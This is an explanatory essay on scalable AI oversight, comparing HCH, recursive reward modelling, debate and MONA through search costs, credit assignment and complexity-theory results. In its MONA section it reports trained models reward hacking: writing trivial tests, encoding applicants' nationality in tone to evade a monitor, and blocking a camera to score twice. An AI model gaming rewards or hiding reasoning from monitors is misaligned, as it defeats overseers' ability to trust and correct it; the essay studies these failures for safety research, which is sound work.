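If a correct answer of this length exists and people can recognise it, the tree will find it, because every string goes to somebody at the bottom. If nobody knows how long the answer is, the tree can try strings of one bit, then two, and so on, which roughly doubles the work. One person will eventually receive a proof that no mathematician has thought of. She won't have thought of it either, since it arrived with her question and she only had to check it. Small steps can therefore produce an idea that nobody in the tree would have had.

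This search also bears on a later objection to splitting up tasks. Critics accept that some problems split well, as assembly lines show, but they point out that a scheme for overseeing AI has to split every problem it is given, and could fail because of a single one that won't split. The search can split every problem with checkable answers, always in the same way, but it requires an enormous number of people.

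Christiano builds a similar search into one of his idealised versions of HCH. The people in it perform two functions. Info(a, Q) rates how useful a piece of advice a is for answering question Q, and Answer(Q, a) answers the question with that advice. The system's reply to Q is

Answer(Q, a*), where a* is the advice with the highest Info(a, Q).

The search covers every piece of advice roughly as long as the description of the program HCH has to match. If the program relies on a trick that can be written down in that length, the search includes it. Christiano assumes here that the search is perfect, and treats whether any practical method could come close as a separate problem. He thinks none of the practical versions he lists would be universal without additional ideas.

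### What the search costs

Each extra bit doubles the size of the tree. For strings of 100 bits, the bottom row has 2¹⁰⁰ people (about 1.3 × 10³⁰). A hundred bits hold only about 12 characters of ordinary text, which is too short for most of Ramanujan's identities, let alone the proofs. If all eight billion people on Earth checked one string every second, they would need about five trillion years. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ strings a second would need 40,000 years. The tree is only 100 levels deep, so the answer would still arrive quickly in the ideal version, where everyone works at once and replies are instant, but any real system would need the labor or computation to do all the checks.

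The 20 towns allow 19!/2 round trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, and 56 bits are enough to number them all. The Held-Karp method takes about 150 million times fewer steps than there are routes. A good method saves this much because it rules out most candidates without checking each one. Every bit that people can settle by reasoning halves the search. If they can settle 60 bits out of 100, about a trillion strings remain, which a computer can search easily.

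Ramanujan's intuition can likewise be seen as a way to skip nearly all the wrong answers. HCH could find the same results without it, but would need far more computation. Brute force therefore doesn't support Christiano's hope for a small overhead, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the answer, even when another program found that answer with little computation.

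The FAQ discusses brute-force search in Go, a board game whose best players rely heavily on intuition. HCH can play Go by exploring the tree of possible moves, but the game has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no real system could explore them all. The FAQ compares iterated amplification on Go with the training of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves, a search explores them, and the network learns from the results to make better suggestions. A model trained this way can pick up shortcuts that nobody in the HCH tree could put into words.

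Translation is harder to split because people know little about how they do it. According to the FAQ, Christiano has said that at some point one may have to rely on a statistical regularity, such as one phrase commonly going with another, without breaking it down further. A tree could find such rules by testing candidates on sentences that people have already translated, though these tests would show only that a rule works, not why.

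### What the search takes for granted

If brute force works, a large enough HCH tree can find any answer that the people in it can check. Mathematics is a favourable case because people can check a proof line by line. Listing candidate answers doesn't help if checking them takes an experiment that the people can't run, or if nobody can say what would make an answer right. Weak HCH is further limited to searching strings short enough for one person to read.

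The check also has to be extremely reliable. If it wrongly accepts one string in a billion, a search through 2¹⁰⁰ strings returns about 10²¹ wrong answers and perhaps only one right one. Ought points out that, in general, the more calls a system makes to people, the more likely it is that one of them fails. Repeating the check helps if the mistakes are independent. With an error rate of one in a thousand, requiring every string to pass eleven separate checks would probably remove all the wrong ones. But the tree consists of copies of one person, and a string that misleads her once will probably mislead her every time.

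A search through every string also includes the strings most likely to fool her. Christiano expects people to behave badly when given arbitrarily complex inputs, so he would limit the inputs to a set small enough that people respond sensibly to all of them. He thinks even this might not be enough, because a team can still go wrong when each member sees only harmless inputs. The restriction does little harm when the task is checking a formal proof, since each person only has to decide whether one line follows from earlier lines by a known rule. Nobody has such rules for judging an economic plan, and a search through every possible plan could return the one people are most easily convinced will work.

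## Does judging only outcomes let recursive reward modelling reach further?

When resources are limited, judging only outcomes probably lets recursive reward modelling solve some tasks that HCH can't, namely those where people can recognise a right answer more easily than they can work one out. Unless the people in HCH can try every possible answer, one of them has to know or discover a method. Under recursive reward modelling, the agent only has to come across a good answer during training, and an assisted human has to notice that it is good.

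### Working out which moves mattered

A game of Go can last more than 200 moves but yields only one result, so to learn from a win, a player has to work out which moves deserve the credit. This is called the credit assignment problem, and Leike and colleagues point out that several ways of teaching an agent leave this problem to the human teacher. To demonstrate good moves, or to rate each move by how much it helps, the teacher must already know which moves are good. Agents taught this way don't usually end up far better than people.

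If the reward depends only on the outcome, trial and error does the work. Suppose an agent reaches the same position thousands of times, and wins 55% of the games in which it plays one move but only 50% of those in which it plays another. Training makes the better move more common, even if nobody can explain the difference. In general, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation s with the highest value of

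r(s, a) + E[v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and v is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. In Go, r is zero until the game ends, so the choice depends almost entirely on v, which the agent can learn by playing. A user who has some idea of what helps can still build hints into the reward.

The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Leike and colleagues describe it as a move no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) report in *MONA* that top players at first took it for a blunder and saw how good it was only after the game. A teacher who rated AlphaGo's moves one at a time would have given this one a low rating.

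Move 37 is good evidence that outcome-based training can go beyond what people know how to teach. It is weaker evidence about HCH's limits, because a large enough tree could also find the move by search. Go's rules also determine who won, whereas recursive reward modelling needs someone to judge the outcome.

That difference matters because a brilliant strategy and a fraudulent one can look alike. Leike and colleagues say that training has to rule out loopholes in the reward without ruling out creative solutions like AlphaGo's Move 37. If an agent earns a high reward in a way nobody understands, it may have discovered something good, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation where the reward is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to check.

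### Producible, confirmable and findable answers

Three properties of a right answer make the comparison more exact:

- It is producible if people can work it out in human-sized steps within their budget.
- It is confirmable if an assisted human can establish that it is right.
- It is findable if training leads an agent to it.

HCH can reach only producible answers. Recursive reward modelling can reach only answers that are both confirmable and findable:

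reach of HCH ⊆ producible

reach of recursive reward modelling ⊆ confirmable ∩ findable

A task is within reach of recursive reward modelling if it has at least one right answer that the agent can find and the evaluator can check. But an agent might find a correct forecast that nobody can check, and never find the argument that would have made it checkable.

Recursive reward modelling therefore goes further wherever an answer is confirmable and findable but not producible. With 40 towns, the Held-Karp method takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, which would take one person more than 500 million years at ten seconds a step. Checking a proposed route takes 20 minutes. If people would need the full method to find any acceptable route, the acceptable routes are confirmable but not producible with any realistic amount of human time.

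This argument depends on the tree having a limited budget. A tree of unlimited size could try every answer, so it could produce anything that people can confirm in small steps, and recursive reward modelling would have no advantage. The comparison above also slightly favours HCH because it treats HCH as an ideal. Iterated amplification has to train a model to give the tree's answers, and that training can fail too.

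The argument depends on findability, because an agent that never succeeds has no successes to learn from. If one attempt in a million succeeds, and a person needs ten minutes to judge each attempt, the first success will take about 19 years of continuous judging on average. A reward model can do most of the judging once it has learned from a sample, but it may not learn what success looks like if the sample contains no successes. Partial credit helps a great deal because it lets an agent improve gradually. A route of 1,050 kilometres is closer to the target than one of 1,200, for example, whereas a proof with one false step may be worthless.

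*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on every step, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The theorem relies on standard assumptions about coverage, which require roughly that the training data already include the kinds of behaviour a good agent would need. It shows that credit assignment need not be a serious obstacle once good attempts occur, but doesn't guarantee that they will occur.

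### Can a judge confirm whatever people can produce?

If the judge could confirm every answer that HCH can produce, HCH could beat recursive reward modelling only on tasks where training failed to find the answer. Whether the judge can confirm all of these answers depends on what the judge receives.

Suppose no round trip through the 20 towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. A tree of people can establish this with the Held-Karp method and answer that no shorter trip exists. A judge who receives only that answer has no route whose length she can check. She could have her assistants run the whole method again and compare the results, but then judging takes as much work as producing the answer, and training needs a great many judgements.

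Now suppose she also receives the working, a table with the shortest length for each of about five million possible questions. She can check any entry against the entries for sets with one town fewer, using at most 18 additions and 17 comparisons. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one entry must disagree with the ones it depends on, and an assistant can show her that entry, so she has to check only one small calculation to reject the answer. Accepting it is harder, because the lack of an objection is evidence that the answer is right only if the assistant would have found a mistake.

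The same reasoning applies to anything an HCH tree produces. Each step was small enough for a person to do, so a person can also check it. A judge can therefore confirm the tree's answer if it comes with the working, provided the judge has a matching budget or an assistant who reliably finds errors. Without the working, the judge may not be able to confirm it. Leike and colleagues likewise expect judging to become easier than answering, even for yes-or-no questions, once the user also asks for an explanation.

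An agent trained on outcomes may not reason in steps that a human could follow, because nothing forces it to. It can learn to write an explanation if the reward depends on one, but the explanation may have little to do with how it found the answer. In mathematics this doesn't matter, since a proof is valid or invalid however its author found it. In other fields, some answers are hard to check even with an explanation.

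### A method overlooked since 1935

A result from 2026 shows mathematicians confirming an idea that none of them had thought of. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The prime numbers are one example. Mathematicians measure the size of such a set A by

f(A) = the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in A.

In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if A contains only very large numbers, f(A) can't be much above 1. The best upper limit previously proved was about 1.399. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture by showing that if every number in A is at least x, f(A) exceeds 1 by at most a constant multiple of 1/log x.

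Their method starts from a large number and keeps dividing it by factors chosen at random. From n, the chain moves to n/q with probability

Λ(q)/log n,

where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and zero otherwise. From 12, for instance, the chain moves to 6 with probability log 2/log 12 (about 28%), to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 (about 44%). These add up to 1, as they do for every n, because each number is a product of primes.

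Each number in the chain divides all the numbers before it, so a chain can include at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that the chain visits each member of A therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting points, the chain visits each a with probability roughly 1/(a log a), which gives the limit on f(A).

GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, generated the initial proof in an autonomous run. The human authors, the first of whom lists OpenAI as his affiliation, produced and reviewed the final proofs, using the model's as starting points where appropriate. Math Inc. also translated a version of the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alexeev and colleagues write that the approach "seems to have been overlooked" since a 1935 paper by Erdős. Much of the earlier work had implicitly used a different chain, which divides by the largest prime factor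 at each step and so goes from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. They also used the new chain to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and to shorten the proof of a result that one of them had already published.

The case shows that people can recognise an idea they had been unable to invent. It doesn't test recursive reward modelling, because the proof came from a finished model and the mathematicians' verdict wasn't a training signal. The judges were also leading experts, and mathematics has an unusually clear standard of correctness. The case also doesn't show that HCH would have failed, since nobody has set a large tree of number theorists to work on the problem.

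Other AI proofs have followed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a proof by a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, of the Erdős-Sós conjecture, which had been open since 1962. The conjecture gives the number of connections a network needs before it must contain every branching pattern of a given size, and the proof turned out to be "surprisingly short and elegant". *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (2026) comes closer to the case of a human assisted by AI. Its author used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to develop the proofs, had it look for faults in them over further passes, and then reviewed the results. Because the same model wrote and checked the proofs, it may have missed the same mistake both times.

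### What people give up

Unlike a proof, an economic plan usually can't convince a reader who knows nothing about its author, so someone judging the plan may want to know how the agent arrived at it. If training rewarded only the outcome, the agent may have no process that the judge can follow. Leike and colleagues accepted this loss of trust in exchange for a scheme that might be more competitive than imitating expert reasoning.

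They suggest two ways to recover some of the trust. People can test the reward model separately from the agent, and if judging is easier than doing, the reward model should be easier to understand and correct than the agent. Designers can also split the agent in two, so that one part writes a plan for people to read and approve and the other carries it out. But if people refused every plan they didn't understand, they would also refuse good plans like Move 37, which would limit what the agent could achieve.

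Leike has described Christiano as leaning further towards process, though he wasn't entirely sure of this. On his account, Christiano expects people to trust a system's output because they guided it closely through every stage. Leike thinks this would sacrifice some competitiveness and might take much more of people's time. He considers the loss of competitiveness bearable for alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market. He is more optimistic about agents that help people evaluate other agents' work by reporting every problem they know of. The main question for him is whether a clever agent could sneak harmful code past a motivated supervisor who has an equally clever assistant.

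The process-based approach may provide less assurance than this contrast suggests, because a model trained to match an HCH tree may still reach its answers by some other method. But people do control what training encourages. A model that learns only from answers people worked out step by step gains nothing from a scheme that none of them would have followed, whereas an agent rewarded for outcomes gains from such a scheme whenever the outcome looks good.

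### Approving each step in advance

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tries to keep that protection without making people produce the answer. Farquhar and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, let the agent propose its own steps, but they never reward a step for what comes of it later. An overseer instead estimates how useful each step will be, without seeing its consequences. In place of the expression used by ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent maximises

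r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The estimate of the future now comes from the overseer, whereas v came from experience. This is meant to prevent what the group calls multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an unwanted strategy whose steps produce that reward only in combination. Under MONA, a step that prepares for a later trick gets no reward from the trick's success.

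The overseer is thus responsible for credit assignment again. In 2018, Leike and colleagues described the benefit and the drawback of earlier short-sighted methods. A user who can't do a backflip can still teach an agent to do one by rewarding the right movements, but she has to know which movements lead to a backflip, and this limits how inventive the agent can be.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two involved language models, and in those both methods used the same rewards. In one of the two, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct, even if they weren't thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests when the program succeeded, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. After about 500 training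 steps, when asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.

The other language-model experiment dealt with loan applications. The model summarised each application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised references to nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 otherwise, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

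0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA reached about this level and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then based its decisions on that tone. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. An overseer reading the summaries and decisions would have had trouble noticing anything wrong.

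The last setting was a toy game on a small grid, in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast from the data that the group had released:

| | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did as intended |
|---|---|---|
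| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval in this game from a policy that already did the task properly, so the overseer knew the solution in advance. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removes the incentive to cheat, but not that people could supply good enough approval for a task they can't do themselves. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may be due more to too little training than to a flaw in the method.

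MONA reaches further than imitation but not as far as training on outcomes. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from the next situation onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. It can improve on each of the expert's choices by one step, whereas a perfect imitator only matches them. But Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for MONA, because nobody foresaw the move's value.

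A result in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains why. Training on step rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best final outcome only if, at every point, some action that leads to that outcome receives more total step reward than every action that doesn't. An overseer who mistakes a winning move for a blunder violates this condition. One remedy, proposed in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026), is to base credit on verified outcomes and use step feedback only to divide that credit among the steps. This makes sense when the outcomes are reliable, but MONA is for cases where they may not be.

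Assistants could extend the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues would allow the agent to explain its proposed step, or the overseer to consult a research team or a prediction market. A strong Go program could have recommended Move 37. However, its recommendation would rest largely on simulated games, and in the loan experiment, the cheating returned when approval was based on simulated outcomes. The researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned again to convey the applicant's nationality without the monitor detecting it, this time through a tone that the frozen copy would respond to.

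## What do models from complexity theory say about the reach of each scheme?

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a problem by how fast the work needed to solve it grows with the length of the question. Since 2018 researchers have used it to estimate the reach, in principle, of schemes for overseeing AI. Under their assumptions, recursive reward modelling reaches at least as far as weak HCH, but the proof doesn't show that it reaches further.

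The estimates use five classes of yes-or-no problems:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in that amount of time. Whether some round trip through a set of towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres is one of them, because the trip itself is the proof.
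- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a power of n, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some power of n.
- R contains every problem that some program can solve if it may take as long as it needs, provided it always stops in the end.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P and R is larger than EXP. Most believe that P, NP and PSPACE also differ from one another, but nobody has proved it.

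*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this way of comparing schemes. In debate, two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. To work out what debate could achieve, the paper models the human as a polynomial-time algorithm, which can solve problems in P, and gives the agents unlimited computing power, so that only the supervision limits what they learn. An agent that copies this judge can solve problems in P, while an agent rewarded for answers the judge can check can solve any problem in NP, because it will find a good answer if one exists.

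### A plan and its worst weakness

Leike and colleagues apply the same idea to reward modelling. Let φ(x) mean that the user approves of the outcome x. In plain reward modelling, the agent looks for an outcome that makes this true, and so settles whether

∃x φ(x),

which reads "there is an x such that φ(x)". If the user can check φ in polynomial time, this corresponds to NP.

Adding a helper changes the formula. In Leike's example, one agent proposes a plan x, another names its largest weakness y, and φ(x, y) means that the plan still passes once the user has considered y. The first agent wins if the plan passes, and the second wins if it fails. The first agent therefore needs a plan that survives every objection:

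∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

where ∀y means "for all y".

Suppose a hospital plans to move its records to a new computer system over a weekend. The plan has a thousand possible weaknesses, and one of them, an untested backup, is fatal. A judge working alone would have to check all thousand. A perfect helper would immediately point to the backup, and the judge would have to check only that. One check is enough because a plan that survives the worst objection also survives the others.

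The "for all" in the formula comes from a helper who wins by finding fault with the plan. If the helper instead won whenever the plan passed, the formula would be ∃x ∃y φ(x, y), which is still only NP because one agent could supply both the plan and the supporting material. Dividing a task into smaller ones, as people in HCH might divide 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into two smaller sums, also adds no "for all".

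If a third agent replies to the objection, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z), and further replies extend it in the same way. Each extra switch between "there is" and "for all" probably brings harder problems within reach. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of switches can grow with the size of the question, two agents who play perfectly can settle any problem in PSPACE.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. She correctly gives 15 for the lower half, so she must claim 11 for the upper half, which contains only 10. Her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way. After six divisions she may claim that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 91 is 7 × 13. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers,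 the debate takes about n rounds, and the judge never tests more than one number.

Leike and colleagues argue by analogy that the widespread belief that P and NP differ supports their assumption that evaluating is often easier than producing. That is reasonable, but P and NP describe how the difficulty of a problem's hardest cases grows with their size, so we can't use them to determine whether economic policy is easier to judge than to make. Some practical tasks may not resemble problems in NP.

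The other lesson is that nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about has a finite number of alternating quantifiers ("there is" and "for all"). Leike and colleagues take this to suggest that recursive reward modelling could cover a very general range of tasks. But writing a statement in this form is much easier than proving or disproving it. The twin prime conjecture holds that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. In the corresponding game, one agent names n and the other has to produce p. Even if real agents played for years and the second won every round, the conjecture would still be open.

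The games above assume perfect play, and a commenter called the analogy loose because real training doesn't find the best answer at each step. If the hospital's helper overlooks the backup, the user has tested the plan only against the weaknesses the helper found. Leike also mentioned that real judgements don't have to be pass or fail, that the user is more closely involved than in the games, and that the agents aren't limited to text.

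### Simulating a program one question at a time

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger (2020) compares the reach of the two schemes, assuming that the person is a polynomial-time algorithm and that training produces optimal models. The person may consult the model during training, and each consultation counts as one step, however much work the model does. A scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the person has some strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer.

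He first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. The people in the tree simulate a Turing machine. Each person receives the machine's current state and the contents of its tape, carries out one step, and asks the next person to continue. The last person reports the result, which the others pass back up. This works as long as the tape's contents fit into one message, so it covers programs that need little memory.

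Hubinger later raised the result to EXP with a method in which nobody has to read the whole tape. The people ask two kinds of question:

1. What state is the machine in after i steps, and what symbol is it reading?
2. After i steps, what symbol is j cells away from the one it is reading?

A person answers the first question by asking for the state and symbol one step earlier, and the symbols immediately to the left and right. These determine what the machine does next. A person answers the second by finding out which way the machine has just moved and asking about the same cell one step earlier. If the machine has just written on that cell, the person already knows the symbol. Every chain of questions ends at step 0, when the tape is in its starting condition.

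The questions stay short even when the program runs for a very long time. A program with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take a fast computer longer than the age of the universe to run, but the number of the last step has only 31 digits. The person at the top asks about that step and reads the verdict from the answer. The tree is about 10³⁰ levels deep, which would be impossible in practice, but the model does not include depth as a constraint.

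Strong HCH can go further because its people can use pointers. Each person receives one pointer to the tape on the left of the machine's position and another to the tape on the right, changes one cell, and passes on updated pointers. The tape can then be any length, so the tree can run any program that eventually stops. These are Hubinger's results with the later correction, along with the result for debate:

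| Scheme | Class it reaches, at least |
|---|---|
| A model imitates an unaided person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | EXP |
| Strong HCH | R |

### How recursive reward modelling gets to EXP

Hubinger doesn't need a new simulation for recursive reward modelling. Instead, he shows that it can copy weak HCH. When the agent M answers a question Q with a, the judge first works out her own answer with M's help, which is H(Q, M) in the notation used to define HCH. She then rewards the agent for coming close to it:

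reward = −(distance between a and H(Q, M)).

The reward is highest when the distance is zero. An optimal agent therefore satisfies

M(Q) = H(Q, M)

for every question, which is exactly the equation that defines HCH. Whatever weak HCH can do, recursive reward modelling can do too, as long as the judge can compare two answers in polynomial time. With yes-or-no questions this is trivial.

The judge in this proof has to work out the answer each time, which recursive reward modelling is supposed to spare her. In the 20-town example, she would have to know the Held-Karp method, apply it with the model's help, and check whether the agent's answer agreed. She is still decomposing generation, and the agent earns reward for matching her result. The proof therefore establishes that recursive reward modelling is no weaker than weak HCH, but it can't show that judging finished answers gives any advantage.

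Hubinger describes his result as an improvement on an earlier one by Leike and colleagues, which he takes to be NP for recursive reward modelling. But Leike and colleagues give NP for plain reward modelling and expect the recursive version to go beyond it. Their plan-and-weakness game is also closer to what they have in mind, because the user in that game never draws up a plan.

A counting argument suggests that recursive reward modelling reaches no further than weak HCH if both schemes use short messages and every chain of questions ends. The argument is not in Hubinger's post, which gives only lower limits and so leaves the question open. If a message can hold at most L bits, where L is a power of n, there are fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ different questions. A computer could answer each of them once and store the replies, as caching does for the 20 towns. This would take exponential time, so weak HCH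 reaches EXP and no further. For recursive reward modelling, the computer could try every possible answer to each question, score it as the judge would, and keep the best. That takes about 2ᴸ times as much work, which is still exponential.

The two schemes may therefore tie in this model, but only because it leaves out most of what distinguishes them. Hubinger requires only that a suitable strategy exists, even if nobody knows it. A commenter pointed out that a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem runs in constant time, so the task is in P, even though mathematicians took more than 350 years to find the proof. The commenter also noted that if an AI invented a fast way to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine, that problem would have been in P all along. The case for recursive reward modelling is that it can help when people don't know such a method,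 and the model can't test this because it assumes that every method is already available to them.

The model also leaves out differences in how much work each task takes. With a perfect helper, regenerating the answer for 20 towns is about as easy for the judge as adding up the legs of a proposed route. But the judge can add up the legs without a helper, while regenerating the answer requires one that has already learned to answer millions of smaller questions correctly.

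### Recursive reward modelling with pointers

Hubinger gives no result for recursive reward modelling with pointers, but the argument here, which extends his proofs, suggests that pointers would take the scheme to R as well. The judge could simulate one step of a program, hand the model pointers to the updated tape, and ask for the final verdict. She would then reward the agent if its verdict matched, so she would only have to compare "yes" or "no" answers, however large the tape.

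If the answer were a pointer, say to a sorted list with a million entries, she would need help comparing it with her own. A helper could point to the first entry where the two lists differ for her to look at. The pointers would also have to be safe from tampering, or an agent could replace the text between checks.

With pointers of unlimited length, recursive reward modelling might even go beyond R, to problems that no program can solve. One such problem is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose an agent claims that a certain program never stops. If the claim is false, a helper with unlimited computing power can produce a pointer to a complete record of the program running and stopping. If the record is fake, another helper can point to a faulty step. The judge only has to check a small piece each time, and an optimal agent always gives the right answer.

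Strong HCH has no equivalent. Its people could run the program for a million steps, then ask others to run it for the next million, and so on. If the program never stops, the chain of questions never ends, and the equation that defines HCH allows either answer. This difference favours decomposing evaluation, but only if agents can search infinitely many records, which no machine can do.

### Optimal models and real ones

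Hubinger makes clear that when a scheme "reaches" a problem, an optimal model's answer is always right, but the person may have no way to verify it. If the model answers that no round trip is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, the person cannot tell from that answer whether the model is optimal or slightly short of optimal. The person's only reason to trust the answer is knowing how good the model is. Hubinger notes that if we count only the problems a polynomial-time person can verify, even debate reaches only NP.

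One commenter on the post argued that if we can't build machines that solve problems outside P, and optimal versions of these schemes would solve such problems, then nobody can build the optimal versions. The commenter concluded that the existing safety arguments, which are about optimal models, don't establish that the models we could build would be safe. This argument originally had to assume that P doesn't contain PSPACE. It no longer needs that assumption now that Hubinger has raised the result to EXP, which is known to be larger than P.

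Hubinger largely agreed but didn't think this was necessarily bad news. He took it to mean that researchers need guarantees that also hold for models that fall short of the optimum. The *Alignment Newsletter*'s summary of the post compared the results to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm would find the best behaviour under ideal conditions. Such a proof doesn't apply directly to the real system, but it is still a worthwhile check, and there is reason to be suspicious of an algorithm that fails it.

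The same discussion raised doubts about treating people as polynomial-time algorithms. Complexity classes describe how fast difficulty grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have fixed limits on time and attention. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is one of the hardest in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though that problem is in P. Irving and colleagues call their arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

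The debate proof is probably the most informative of those discussed here about how a scheme might work in practice. Nobody expects a real HCH tree to solve problems by simulating a Turing machine, but the debate proof relies on two sides narrowing a dispute until the judge can settle it, which is also how debate is supposed to encourage honesty. Later work has made the proof's assumptions about the resources debate requires more realistic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* seeks to avoid making the honest side simulate exponentially many steps, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect.

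### Human judgement as a black box

Some proofs in complexity theory fail when the judge is a human, because they require the judge's decision process to be written as a formula. We can ask a person whether a paragraph is fair, but we can't write her judgement that way. Complexity theorists call this kind of black box an oracle: anyone can query it without seeing how it works. A result relativises if it remains true when everyone involved has access to the same oracle. An interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. In June 2025, the Alignment Team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed as a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

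The rule excludes one of the best-known theorems in the field, IP = PSPACE. According to this theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE. This would make a second, competing agent unnecessary. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

x and y → xy

x or y → 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

The verifier can now test other values of x, such as x = 7. If the prover lies, it has to replace the correct polynomial with a different one. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most 10, have the same value at no more than 10 points, so a test at one of a million values, chosen at random, exposes the lie with a probability of at least 99.999%.

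Now suppose that part of the formula is "the judge finds this sentence polite". The judge can give her opinion of any sentence stored as zeros and ones, but not of one in which a bit is 7. The trick therefore fails, and with a random oracle no method lets a single prover cover everything in PSPACE.

Debate avoids the problem because its proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of φ. The agents take turns choosing x and y, and the judge then gives a verdict, using either a formula or her own taste. The plan-and-weakness game relativises for the same reason. Hubinger's simulations also relativise, provided the simulated program makes only short oracle queries, because the person carrying out a query step can then query the oracle herself. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a later model of debate that explicitly represents human judgement as an oracle.

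The results that pass this test are not equally reassuring. An interactive proof is supposed to protect the verifier from a prover who lies, whereas Hubinger's proofs assume that every model the person consults is optimal. If one helper in the simulation gives a false reply, everyone above it may rely on that reply. Debate can catch a false statement only if the opposing debater is able and motivated to expose it.

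In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider it a serious weakness that debate needs two agents of equal ability, one of them truthful. They ask how much a single prover can do when the computation relies on an oracle, and report an earlier proof that it can't handle every such computation. The difficult cases are those where every reply from the oracle matters. If the question is whether the number of fair passages in a contract is odd, one wrong judgement changes the answer, so the verifier has to check every passage.

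Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough for two kinds of problem. In the first, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs to consult it only once, although the guarantee holds only against provers limited to polynomial time. Human judgement is unlikely to have this form. The second, more promising kind covers "robust" computations, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's replies are wrong. Chen and colleagues think this is a natural condition for human judgement, since people make mistakes anyway, and it may be possible to meet it by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

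Robustness allows the verifier to make spot checks. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages, and the verdict would stay the same even if 1% of the judgements were wrong. To change the verdict, a dishonest prover would have to falsify more than 100 judgements. If the verifier checks 459 passages at random, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one false judgement. A contract a hundred times longer would need no more checks. The full protocols also have to ensure that the prover asked the right questions and combined the replies correctly.

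Many real contracts aren't robust, though, because a single clause can make the whole agreement bad. The same 459 checks would include that clause less than 5% of the time, whereas a helper rewarded for finding the worst weakness only has to point to it.

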